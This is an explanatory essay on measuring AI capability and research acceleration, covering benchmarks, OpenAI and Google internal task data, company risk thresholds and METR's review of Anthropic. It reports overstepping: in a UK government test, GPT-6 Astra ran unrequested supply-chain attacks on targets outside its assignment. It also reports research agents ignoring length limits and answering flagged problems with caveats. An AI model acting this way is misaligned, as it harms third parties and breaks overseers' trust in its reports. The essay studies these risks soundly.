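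Two of the best-known critics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations need time to adapt. In the newsletter's *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan complains that the public hears about rising benchmark scores and concludes that agents will soon take everyone's job. That may happen, he says, but his team at Princeton University tries to include in its evaluations "the factors beyond capability that matter for real-world deployment". Reliability is one such factor. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls METR's 50% success rate "a low bar".

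Narayanan and Kapoor still run tests, but they try to make them resemble real projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a July 2026 study in which the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down the papers' main questions. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing and model access to answer the questions and write their own papers. The agents couldn't have seen the original papers' results in training or found them online.

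The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. They found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon dropped these after trying them on poor or synthetic data. When the agents' own reviewing tools flagged problems, the agents mostly added caveats. They also broke explicit length limits and stopped with more than half their model budget unused. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have favoured their own approach. The ignored instructions and unused budget are harder to attribute to the reviewers' preferences.

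### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests AI on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and engineers, wrote based on their own work. The professionals also supplied a finished product for each task, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Others in the same occupation compare the AI's version with the human one, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or declare a tie. The best model at launch won or tied just under half the time. *After Automation* puts the leading models of 2026 at about 85%.

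Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) credits OpenAI with involving hundreds of experts to make GDPval's tasks realistic, probably at a cost of millions of dollars. But it still calls trying to predict automation from benchmarks "fundamentally flawed". Like METR's tasks, a GDPval task comes with complete instructions and files, and the model delivers its answer once.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

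The two tests appeared a month apart and covered models of the same generation, yet results on one suggested near-parity with professionals and results on the other almost total failure. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work, since GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the freelance projects require an agent to produce video, sound or 3D models and notice what is wrong with them. Taking tasks from paid work therefore still leaves the problem of choosing which tasks to include. The 2.5% figure also predates every model of 2026, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

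### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

Companies can also examine the requests that their staff make to agents during the working day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

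OpenAI explained its method in the September edition of the report. An AI agent classified the researchers' sessions, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reports that OpenAI updated the method for the November edition, so the figures in the two editions may not be comparable.

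If the November figures also omit uncertain outcomes, the true success rates could differ considerably from the published ones. For example, if 32 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 38 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. As far as its two reports indicate, OpenAI has not had outsiders grade the same sessions.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work:

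| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models) | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's data. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

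In OpenAI's results, agents did worst at writing serving code, even though a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. They did much better at answering questions, where a good answer is harder to define. Checkability alone can't explain these results, despite the common view that agents do well wherever a computer can check the answer. METR's finding that models are weak at designing evaluations suggests that judgement matters too.

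The spread also makes the rise since March harder to interpret, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, as OpenAI warns. For example, if agents did only monitoring, with a constant 79% success rate, and serving code, with a constant 25%, their overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% as monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks. But according to the September edition, researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

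### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. Naam estimates the length of task that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time, then compares it with the length implied by models' ECI scores, using the rule that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling in task length.

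| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on internal tasks | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Ratio of the benchmark-based estimate to the internal figure | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark-based estimate | About 9 hours | About 6 hours |

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, it published its data in a chart similar to OpenAI's, but covering only one period. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, also finds that some parts of AI research "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the raw data would give because he adjusts for ambiguous or unsolvable requests from researchers and for errors in the agents' tools.

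Naam accepts that the benchmark charts may be "narrowly correct" about the tasks they measure, but he objects to how people use them. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, has estimated from Anthropic's internal index that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, overestimated the length of real tasks more than 100-fold. AI 2027 had warned that benchmark times and real working times could differ considerably.

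Even a very large gap would not mean that either measurement is wrong, because models' horizons vary widely between kinds of task. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that models can find a fact in texts that most people would need days to read, but fail at other jobs that take people minutes. Their horizons on METR's software tasks and on the requests of OpenAI's researchers could also be very different.

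### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the gap may come from how people measure human time. METR's times come from people new to the code, who were 5 to 18 times slower than regular maintainers in METR's check. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who knows the code well, the same task would appear much shorter in OpenAI's data than in METR's. Dividing Naam's 33-fold gap by 5 to 18 leaves a twofold to sevenfold gap. Naam puts this difference in human times at up to tenfold and argues that it is too small to explain his gaps, which is correct for most of the range. But OpenAI's September description refers only to the time "a human" would take, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the correction should be.

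The 80% success rate also makes the result very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, if one request in ten were impossible for anyone to fulfil, the 80% horizon would fall to about 22 minutes but the 50% horizon only to about three hours. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, so his 16-minute figure is only as reliable as his estimate of how many requests were faulty. Mistakes in estimating task length have a similar effect. If a classifier labels some three-hour tasks as ten-minute ones, agents' failures on them will be counted as failures on short tasks.

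A 50% horizon is less sensitive to both problems. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough estimate with METR's formula, treating the two groups of tasks as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's partly by luck, since he adjusted the success rates and this calculation doesn't. A benchmark-based 80% horizon of 9 hours would usually correspond to a 50% horizon of about 45 hours, 20 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. The gap is therefore smaller at 50% success than at 80%, but still large. Given this and the uncertainty about human times, 33-fold looks like a high estimate of a real difference.

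### Slower growth or only a lower level?

Lower performance on internal tasks would delay the automation of research, but not for very long if it rose as fast as benchmark performance. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so with a doubling every four months, agents would reach today's benchmark performance on internal tasks in about 20 months. In METR's data, agents improved at a similar rate on the messier tasks, so Todd likewise thinks AI is still on course to master such work, but later.

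Naam disagrees. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict, so the gap is widening. The rough estimates from OpenAI's rates support his view at 80% success, where the horizon would take about 19 months to double, but not at 50%, where it doubled in about five months.

The 50% estimate deserves more weight because it is closer to the task lengths for which OpenAI published completion rates. The 80% estimate extends a line from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes, and small changes in those rates can reverse its trend. If agents had completed 11% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month would have been 22 minutes, longer than October's. Naam's series is better evidence on this point, but it covers only four months, during which the mix of tasks may have changed.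 Agents clearly perform worse on OpenAI's internal tasks than on benchmarks, but the data don't yet show that they are improving more slowly.

### When a failed task still saves time

OpenAI's rates count only tasks that agents completed without help, but people can benefit from an agent that needs help. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and an agent has a 46% chance of completing it. If checking the result takes 30 minutes, and the researcher starts again from scratch after every failure, the task takes 2 hours 7 minutes on average. Using the agent saves time as long as checking takes less than about 83 minutes. The saving is greater if a failed attempt produces something the researcher can use, and smaller if the researcher overlooks a mistake. In the September edition, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one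 human intervention.

OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents. In a survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer paired with a 2024 model.

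These choices were hypothetical, and the people making them build the product and weren't spending their own money. The same researchers complained of poor research judgement and of "AI slop" that needs close review, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. The survey is still good evidence that an agent can be useful with a success rate below 50%. It is weaker evidence of how much time agents save, since people can misjudge that.

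### More code, but fewer extra releases

Researchers can measure output instead of asking people how much time they saved. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that programmers using AI made 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). In a study that MIT Sloan publicised in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not increase to match.

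One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. If writing code took 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, releases would increase by about 30%. People would still have to decide what to build, review the code and deal with users. AI may also make it easier to write code that nobody needs, which would help explain the downloads. Counts of code are not enough to judge an agent's capability, because it may be excellent at coding but limited by the people around it, or it may be producing a lot of code of little value.

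OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own output. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown. Posts in one of its main technical help channels declined, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed help with experiments. This suggests that agents were answering questions that colleagues used to answer, but it doesn't establish that research as a whole moved faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

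### Why adoption and revenue are poor measures

AI adoption and revenue can rise or fall without any change in what a model can do. Both are useful for other purposes, but people sometimes treat them as the ultimate test of whether AI works. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, roughly quadrupled in two months, from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, while the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double. Researchers were running more agents at once, and each agent may have been no better than before.

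Revenue also depends on prices. A company that halves its price and sells the same amount of work earns half as much, even though its model is just as capable. Models that companies keep for internal use earn nothing directly, and these may include the strongest ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford saying that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. Low adoption is also hard to interpret. A hospital may reject an agent because it makes mistakes, or because nobody has settled who would be liable for them.

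### Data that would settle the question

The best evidence would come from giving the same models both kinds of task under the same rules. A company could draw a random sample from all the work on its researchers' lists, including work they wouldn't normally delegate. It could restore each project to its starting state and have every new model attempt it. Outside reviewers would grade the results without knowing which model or person had produced them. They would also record how long people spent helping the agent and checking its work.

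To make the horizons comparable, the company would need to time two groups of people on some of the tasks, one familiar with the code and one new to it. If a model's improvement on METR's suite then predicted its improvement on the company's sample, researchers could measure how much shorter horizons are on the company's tasks and adjust test results accordingly. If new models improved more slowly on the sample than on the suite, the gap would be growing, and forecasts based on the benchmarks would overestimate the pace of progress.

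Such a study would be expensive, and companies would have to keep the sample out of their training data. It would be much easier for Anthropic and other companies to publish the kind of internal data that OpenAI and Google have already published, as Naam asks. OpenAI could make its figures more informative by reporting monthly success rates for each kind of work, along with the share of uncertain outcomes. Readers could then recalculate the rise since March while holding the mix of tasks constant.

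## Warning thresholds and AI that speeds up AI research

Such a study would take a long time, and a company about to release a dangerous system can't wait for the result. Many people who work on AI safety think we can prepare for the dangers of general intelligence without first settling what it is. A developer or a government can instead name the abilities that would greatly change the risk and set a capability threshold for each. This is a level of ability, fixed in advance, that triggers safeguards or other duties when a model reaches it.

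Setting the threshold early makes it harder for a company with a finished model and close competitors to decide that the danger is acceptable after all. The approach requires precise thresholds, good evidence, and someone willing to announce that a model has crossed a threshold.

### How company thresholds work

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other developers followed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains the common idea: the company tests each model for dangerous abilities and holds back a model that is too risky until it has sufficient safeguards. These thresholds, paraphrased from the two companies' 2025 policies, show the kind of wording they use:

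| Area | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | High: helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Critical: fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
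| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them | Substantially helps a moderately well-funded state programme |
| Anthropic, AI research | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Causes a dramatic acceleration in AI progress |

OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before the release of a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. An internal safety group reviews the evidence, including automated tests and experts' attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Anthropic's 2025 policy matched higher levels of risk with stricter protections, called AI Safety Levels, and left the decision to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need Level 3, after testers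 found that it might help novices make biological weapons.

Phrases such as "significantly helps" leave a lot to the judgement of the companies, which can also change the rules. Obsolete reported that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define Level 4, including tests for its warning signs, before it reached Level 3, but then released Opus 4 without the detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one included general capability thresholds for Level 4. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy again and, according to Semafor, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Companies have good reasons to revise rules they wrote when they knew less, but they are not held back much by promises they can revise at any time.

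OpenAI restricted the use of GPT-6 Astra but still released it after the model reached Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in this area, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, about seven months after it had first treated a model as High in that area. It began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

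The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. TNW reports that in 29.2% of runs, all in simulation, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that the victim will later install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside Astra's assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. A threshold based on ability alone would miss this tendency, because two models equally able to carry out such an attack could differ in how often they do so unasked.

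A list of thresholds can also leave out a danger. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, criticizes Anthropic's August 2026 report for omitting cyberattacks from its core threats, which are autonomy, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks companies have to deal with them in practice.

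### Why automated AI research is a special case

Most thresholds each concern one kind of harm, but automated AI research could lead models to reach all the other thresholds sooner. If a company expects a model to reach a dangerous level in two years and its research then doubles in speed, the company has one year to prepare. The same speed-up would also bring medical and scientific benefits sooner.

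The effect could be much larger with recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict automation could compress many years of progress into months.

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If every generation requires the same amount of work, the next three take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, and the total never exceeds 36 months, however many generations follow. If each generation requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, every one takes 12 months and nothing speeds up. A shortage of computing power or data could also slow the process. Researchers therefore want to know how much AI is speeding up research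 now and what might hold it back.

### Early signs inside Anthropic

Companies once relied on tests of whether a model could do typical research tasks, but these tests no longer help much. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" that month, but was less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated. Attention has moved to measuring how AI affects the company's own work.

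Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. These figures call for caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and because the share can rise without any human work being automated. For example, if people still lead the same 100 projects as before, and Claude leads 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have started, Claude's share is 26%.

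The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years earlier, and that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the quality and wordiness of the code have not changed. Others at METR disagree with him.

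A simple formula shows why they can. Suppose output equals (code)^s × (everything else)^(1−s), where *s* is the importance of code. If code increases eightfold and everything else is unchanged, output doubles when *s* is one third and more than doubles when *s* is higher. In the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, a 2.8-fold increase in code came with only a 1.3-fold increase in software releases, which would put *s* at about a quarter. Eight times the code would then raise output about 1.7-fold. AI research is not ordinary software development, so this figure is no more certain than Kwa's, but it shows that the result depends heavily on *s*, which nobody has measured for AI research.

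Staff estimates are much higher. Power users of an earlier Claude model reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean of over 3x, according to a thread quoted in *wunan's Shortform*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

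People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI agents have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at estimating their effect. Even an accurate estimate of speed can mislead, because a researcher who can produce a chart 12 times as fast might make many charts that she wouldn't have thought worth the effort before. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and the value of the work in a survey that May.

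An outside estimate from early 2026 was much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year, rising to 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

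Anthropic then gave METR much greater access. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined how far AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's list of what it could see, which Zvi quotes, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, measures of training efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, counts of code and spending on agents. The team held about 15 interviews on topics both sides had agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant data because it considered them too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

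METR published its report on 5 November. Its main findings were:

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| How fast are capabilities improving on well-specified tasks? | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| How much faster has Anthropic's benchmark index grown since October 2025? | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
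| Did faster growth in training compute cause this? | No, with confidence |
| How much of the acceleration comes from using AI? | About 80% as of October 2026, tentatively; other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025 |
| Will anything stop progress in the next 12 months? | No evidence of a major bottleneck, but low confidence |

On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people. AI did little research entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that it would soon do more.

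The result surprised METR's team, which had good reasons to doubt that there would be a substantial acceleration. In a text reprinted in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that research tends to bring diminishing returns and that AI progress depends heavily on computing power. To double the overall pace, a company would probably have to increase its other inputs greatly. The conclusion is more credible because the team changed its mind after seeing the internal data, though some members still disagreed with one another.

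METR also says the true acceleration could be smaller than it estimates, because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It adds that the acceleration could instead be larger, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects.

### How the ratio depends on the dates and the models

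To get the 1.9, METR compares the slopes of two lines, one fitted to the scores before October 2025 and the other to those after it. The choice of that date can change the result considerably, especially if one model was an unusually large improvement. Suppose a company gains 4 points every quarter, except for one quarter in which a much larger model adds another 8:

| | October | January | April | July | October |
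|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 150 | 154 | 166 | 170 | 174 |

The normal rate is 16 points a year. An analyst who measures the rate from a chosen starting month to the latest score gets these ratios:

| Starting month | Ratio calculated in April | Ratio calculated the next October |
|---|---|---|
| October | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| January | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| April | Not yet possible | 1.0 |

The company's normal rate of progress never changed, but an analyst could report that progress had tripled in speed or had not sped up at all, depending on the period measured. The estimate is highest for a short period that begins just before the jump.

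When Anthropic analyzed the trend in the spring of 2026, soon after it built Mythos Preview, the measured acceleration depended on the position of the break. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger increase depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview's high score two months after Opus 4.6.

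METR had half a year more data, which made its estimate much less sensitive to one model. Even so, Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within METR's main analysis.

The figure also depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the safety document released with the model. METR's figure was higher because METR added scores for newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these, which the report calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Zvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate,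 but that the internal models rule this out.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) tested the same idea by having Claude redraw METR's graph. A jump at Mythos fits the data well, but only if growth is also 1.63 times as fast afterwards. The ratio is 1.69 if the faster growth begins ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently. These are informal fits to a few points with large error bars, so the difference between 1.6 and 1.9 means little, but they suggest that a one-off jump can't fully explain the data.

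All these ratios also depend on each AECI point representing the same amount of capability, which nobody has established for this index or for Epoch AI's. The finding that Anthropic's scores have risen faster is therefore more certain than the claim that its models' abilities have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

### Competing explanations

When METR includes other companies' models in the analysis, the ratio falls to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic was behind its rivals in the earlier period and then grew quickly by adopting methods they had already worked out. Its growth would then slow once it caught up. This would fit METR's concern that the earlier rate was unusually low. But as far as METR could tell, the other companies' figures don't include their unreleased models, so the lower ratio may also miss those companies' recent progress.

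A second kind of catch-up could happen within Anthropic. dprkay found that scores for its Opus models had risen by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. If both rates continued, Opus would soon overtake Mythos. One possible explanation is distillation, in which Anthropic would train Opus on the outputs of the stronger Mythos models. Distillation can raise a smaller model's score quickly, but only until the score approaches the larger model's. dprkay thinks this is a partial explanation at most, because the newest models are close to the Mythos trend.

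Anthropic may also have sped up by spending more. METR rules out faster growth in training compute, but companies also spend money on things such as researchers, experiments, training data and running AI agents. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, which one called the biggest factor and the other called one of the two biggest. If Anthropic doubled its research staff while also increasing its use of AI tools, it would be hard to tell how much of any speedup came from each.

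Spending on agents makes the distinction even harder to draw. A company that runs ten times as many agents uses more AI but also spends more money. METR would count the benefit as AI's contribution, but an economist might attribute it to investment, in which case the speed-up would last only as long as the company could keep raising its budget. This matters for forecasts because recursive self-improvement requires better models, not just higher spending, to produce further gains.

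METR tries to divide the credit for the acceleration, attributing 80% of the increase in speed to AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI's share of the increase is 0.8 of the old rate. Without AI, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be making its research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), not twice as fast. The same arithmetic gives 1.2 times for an overall acceleration of 1.3-fold and 2.1 times for a threefold one. These figures treat AI's contribution and the remaining 20% as separate amounts that add up, although a new researcher with good agents probably contributes more than either would alone.

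The public can't check how METR divided the speed-up between AI and other causes because Anthropic removed part of the evidence about the other causes. One researcher's preferred explanation appears in the published report only as a redacted factor unrelated to AI. Zvi notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up deserves less confidence than the claim that a speed-up occurred.

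### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR reviewed the public report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

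Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". The threshold is meant to warn of much faster progress to come, so announcing late that it had been crossed would defeat its purpose.

Anthropic and Cotra could partly be answering different questions. Anthropic's August statement compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. The October 2024 version of its policy described dramatic acceleration as two years' worth of progress in one, relative to the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Progress could therefore meet the 2024 description even if AI made research only 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

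The 2024 description measured progress in effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better methods, whereas the AECI measures benchmark scores. It also used an older baseline than METR did. If AI progress had already sped up in 2024, as Epoch AI found, twice the pace of 2024 and 2025 would be more than twice the average pace before that. Anthropic can therefore fall on either side of the threshold depending on how the policy is read, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to settle the matter in advance.

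Given METR's range, Anthropic's August statement may have been defensible as an answer to the narrower question. But the evidence was close enough to the threshold to justify treating it as crossed, as OpenAI had done when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR by promising that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks and explain where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

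### What outsiders can establish

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and to say whether its findings depended on that material. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

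McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Such a roadmap would worsen the danger METR was studying. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

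McCandlish's argument is strongest for technical methods, because a rival that learned which training technique had helped most could copy it, and disclosing the technique would do little for safety. The argument is weaker for the size of an effect. Anthropic could say, for example, that hiring accounted for a tenth of the speed-up without revealing whom it hired or what they did. McCandlish also has interests in the outcome. He is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

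Evaluators have had better terms before. For a 2025 review of the risk that Claude might sabotage its users' work, Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, METR studied the danger of rogue agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Research speed may be harder to discuss in public because evidence about the danger also shows how to compete.

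METR's independence is also open to question. It takes no payment for these assessments, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that the companies provide access and tokens, which it also uses for other work. A company that disliked its findings could refuse it access in future. The record so far is mildly reassuring, since METR sharply criticised Anthropic's February report and then received greater access, but relying on a single evaluator that needs the companies' continued goodwill is still fragile.

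Even with these limits, an outside team can compare a company's public statements with its internal data, which readers of the company's report can't do. METR found an important difference between the two. An outside team can't prove that it saw everything relevant, because the company decides which data to collect and which to withhold. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also gathered much of the data and did some of the analysis.

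A second group with access to the same unredacted evidence could test whether METR's conclusions depend on its own assumptions. According to Zvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. Anthropic could also publish the redacted evidence after a delay, once rivals had less to gain from it. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report, which would not require the company's consent.

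## Testing systems that outperform people

METR could measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving without asking whether they had overtaken human researchers. But most capability tests depend on people to write the questions, mark the answers and supply the baseline, and each of these steps can fail when a system is better than the people involved.

A human baseline can't rank two systems that both beat every expert. The questions may also be too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's settings, so a much stronger model could hardly score higher. Marking can also fail, because a grader who disagrees with a stronger system can't always tell which of them is wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal, translated into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer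 check every step of a proof. AI models then looked for mistakes and found seven cases where the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A grader who used the original paper as the answer key would have marked those findings wrong.

### One task, one field, most fields

People often call a system "superhuman" or "superintelligent" without making clear how much they are claiming. The claims need very different evidence:

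| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Superhuman at one task | Repeated wins over the best people available, with stated limits on time, tools and cost |
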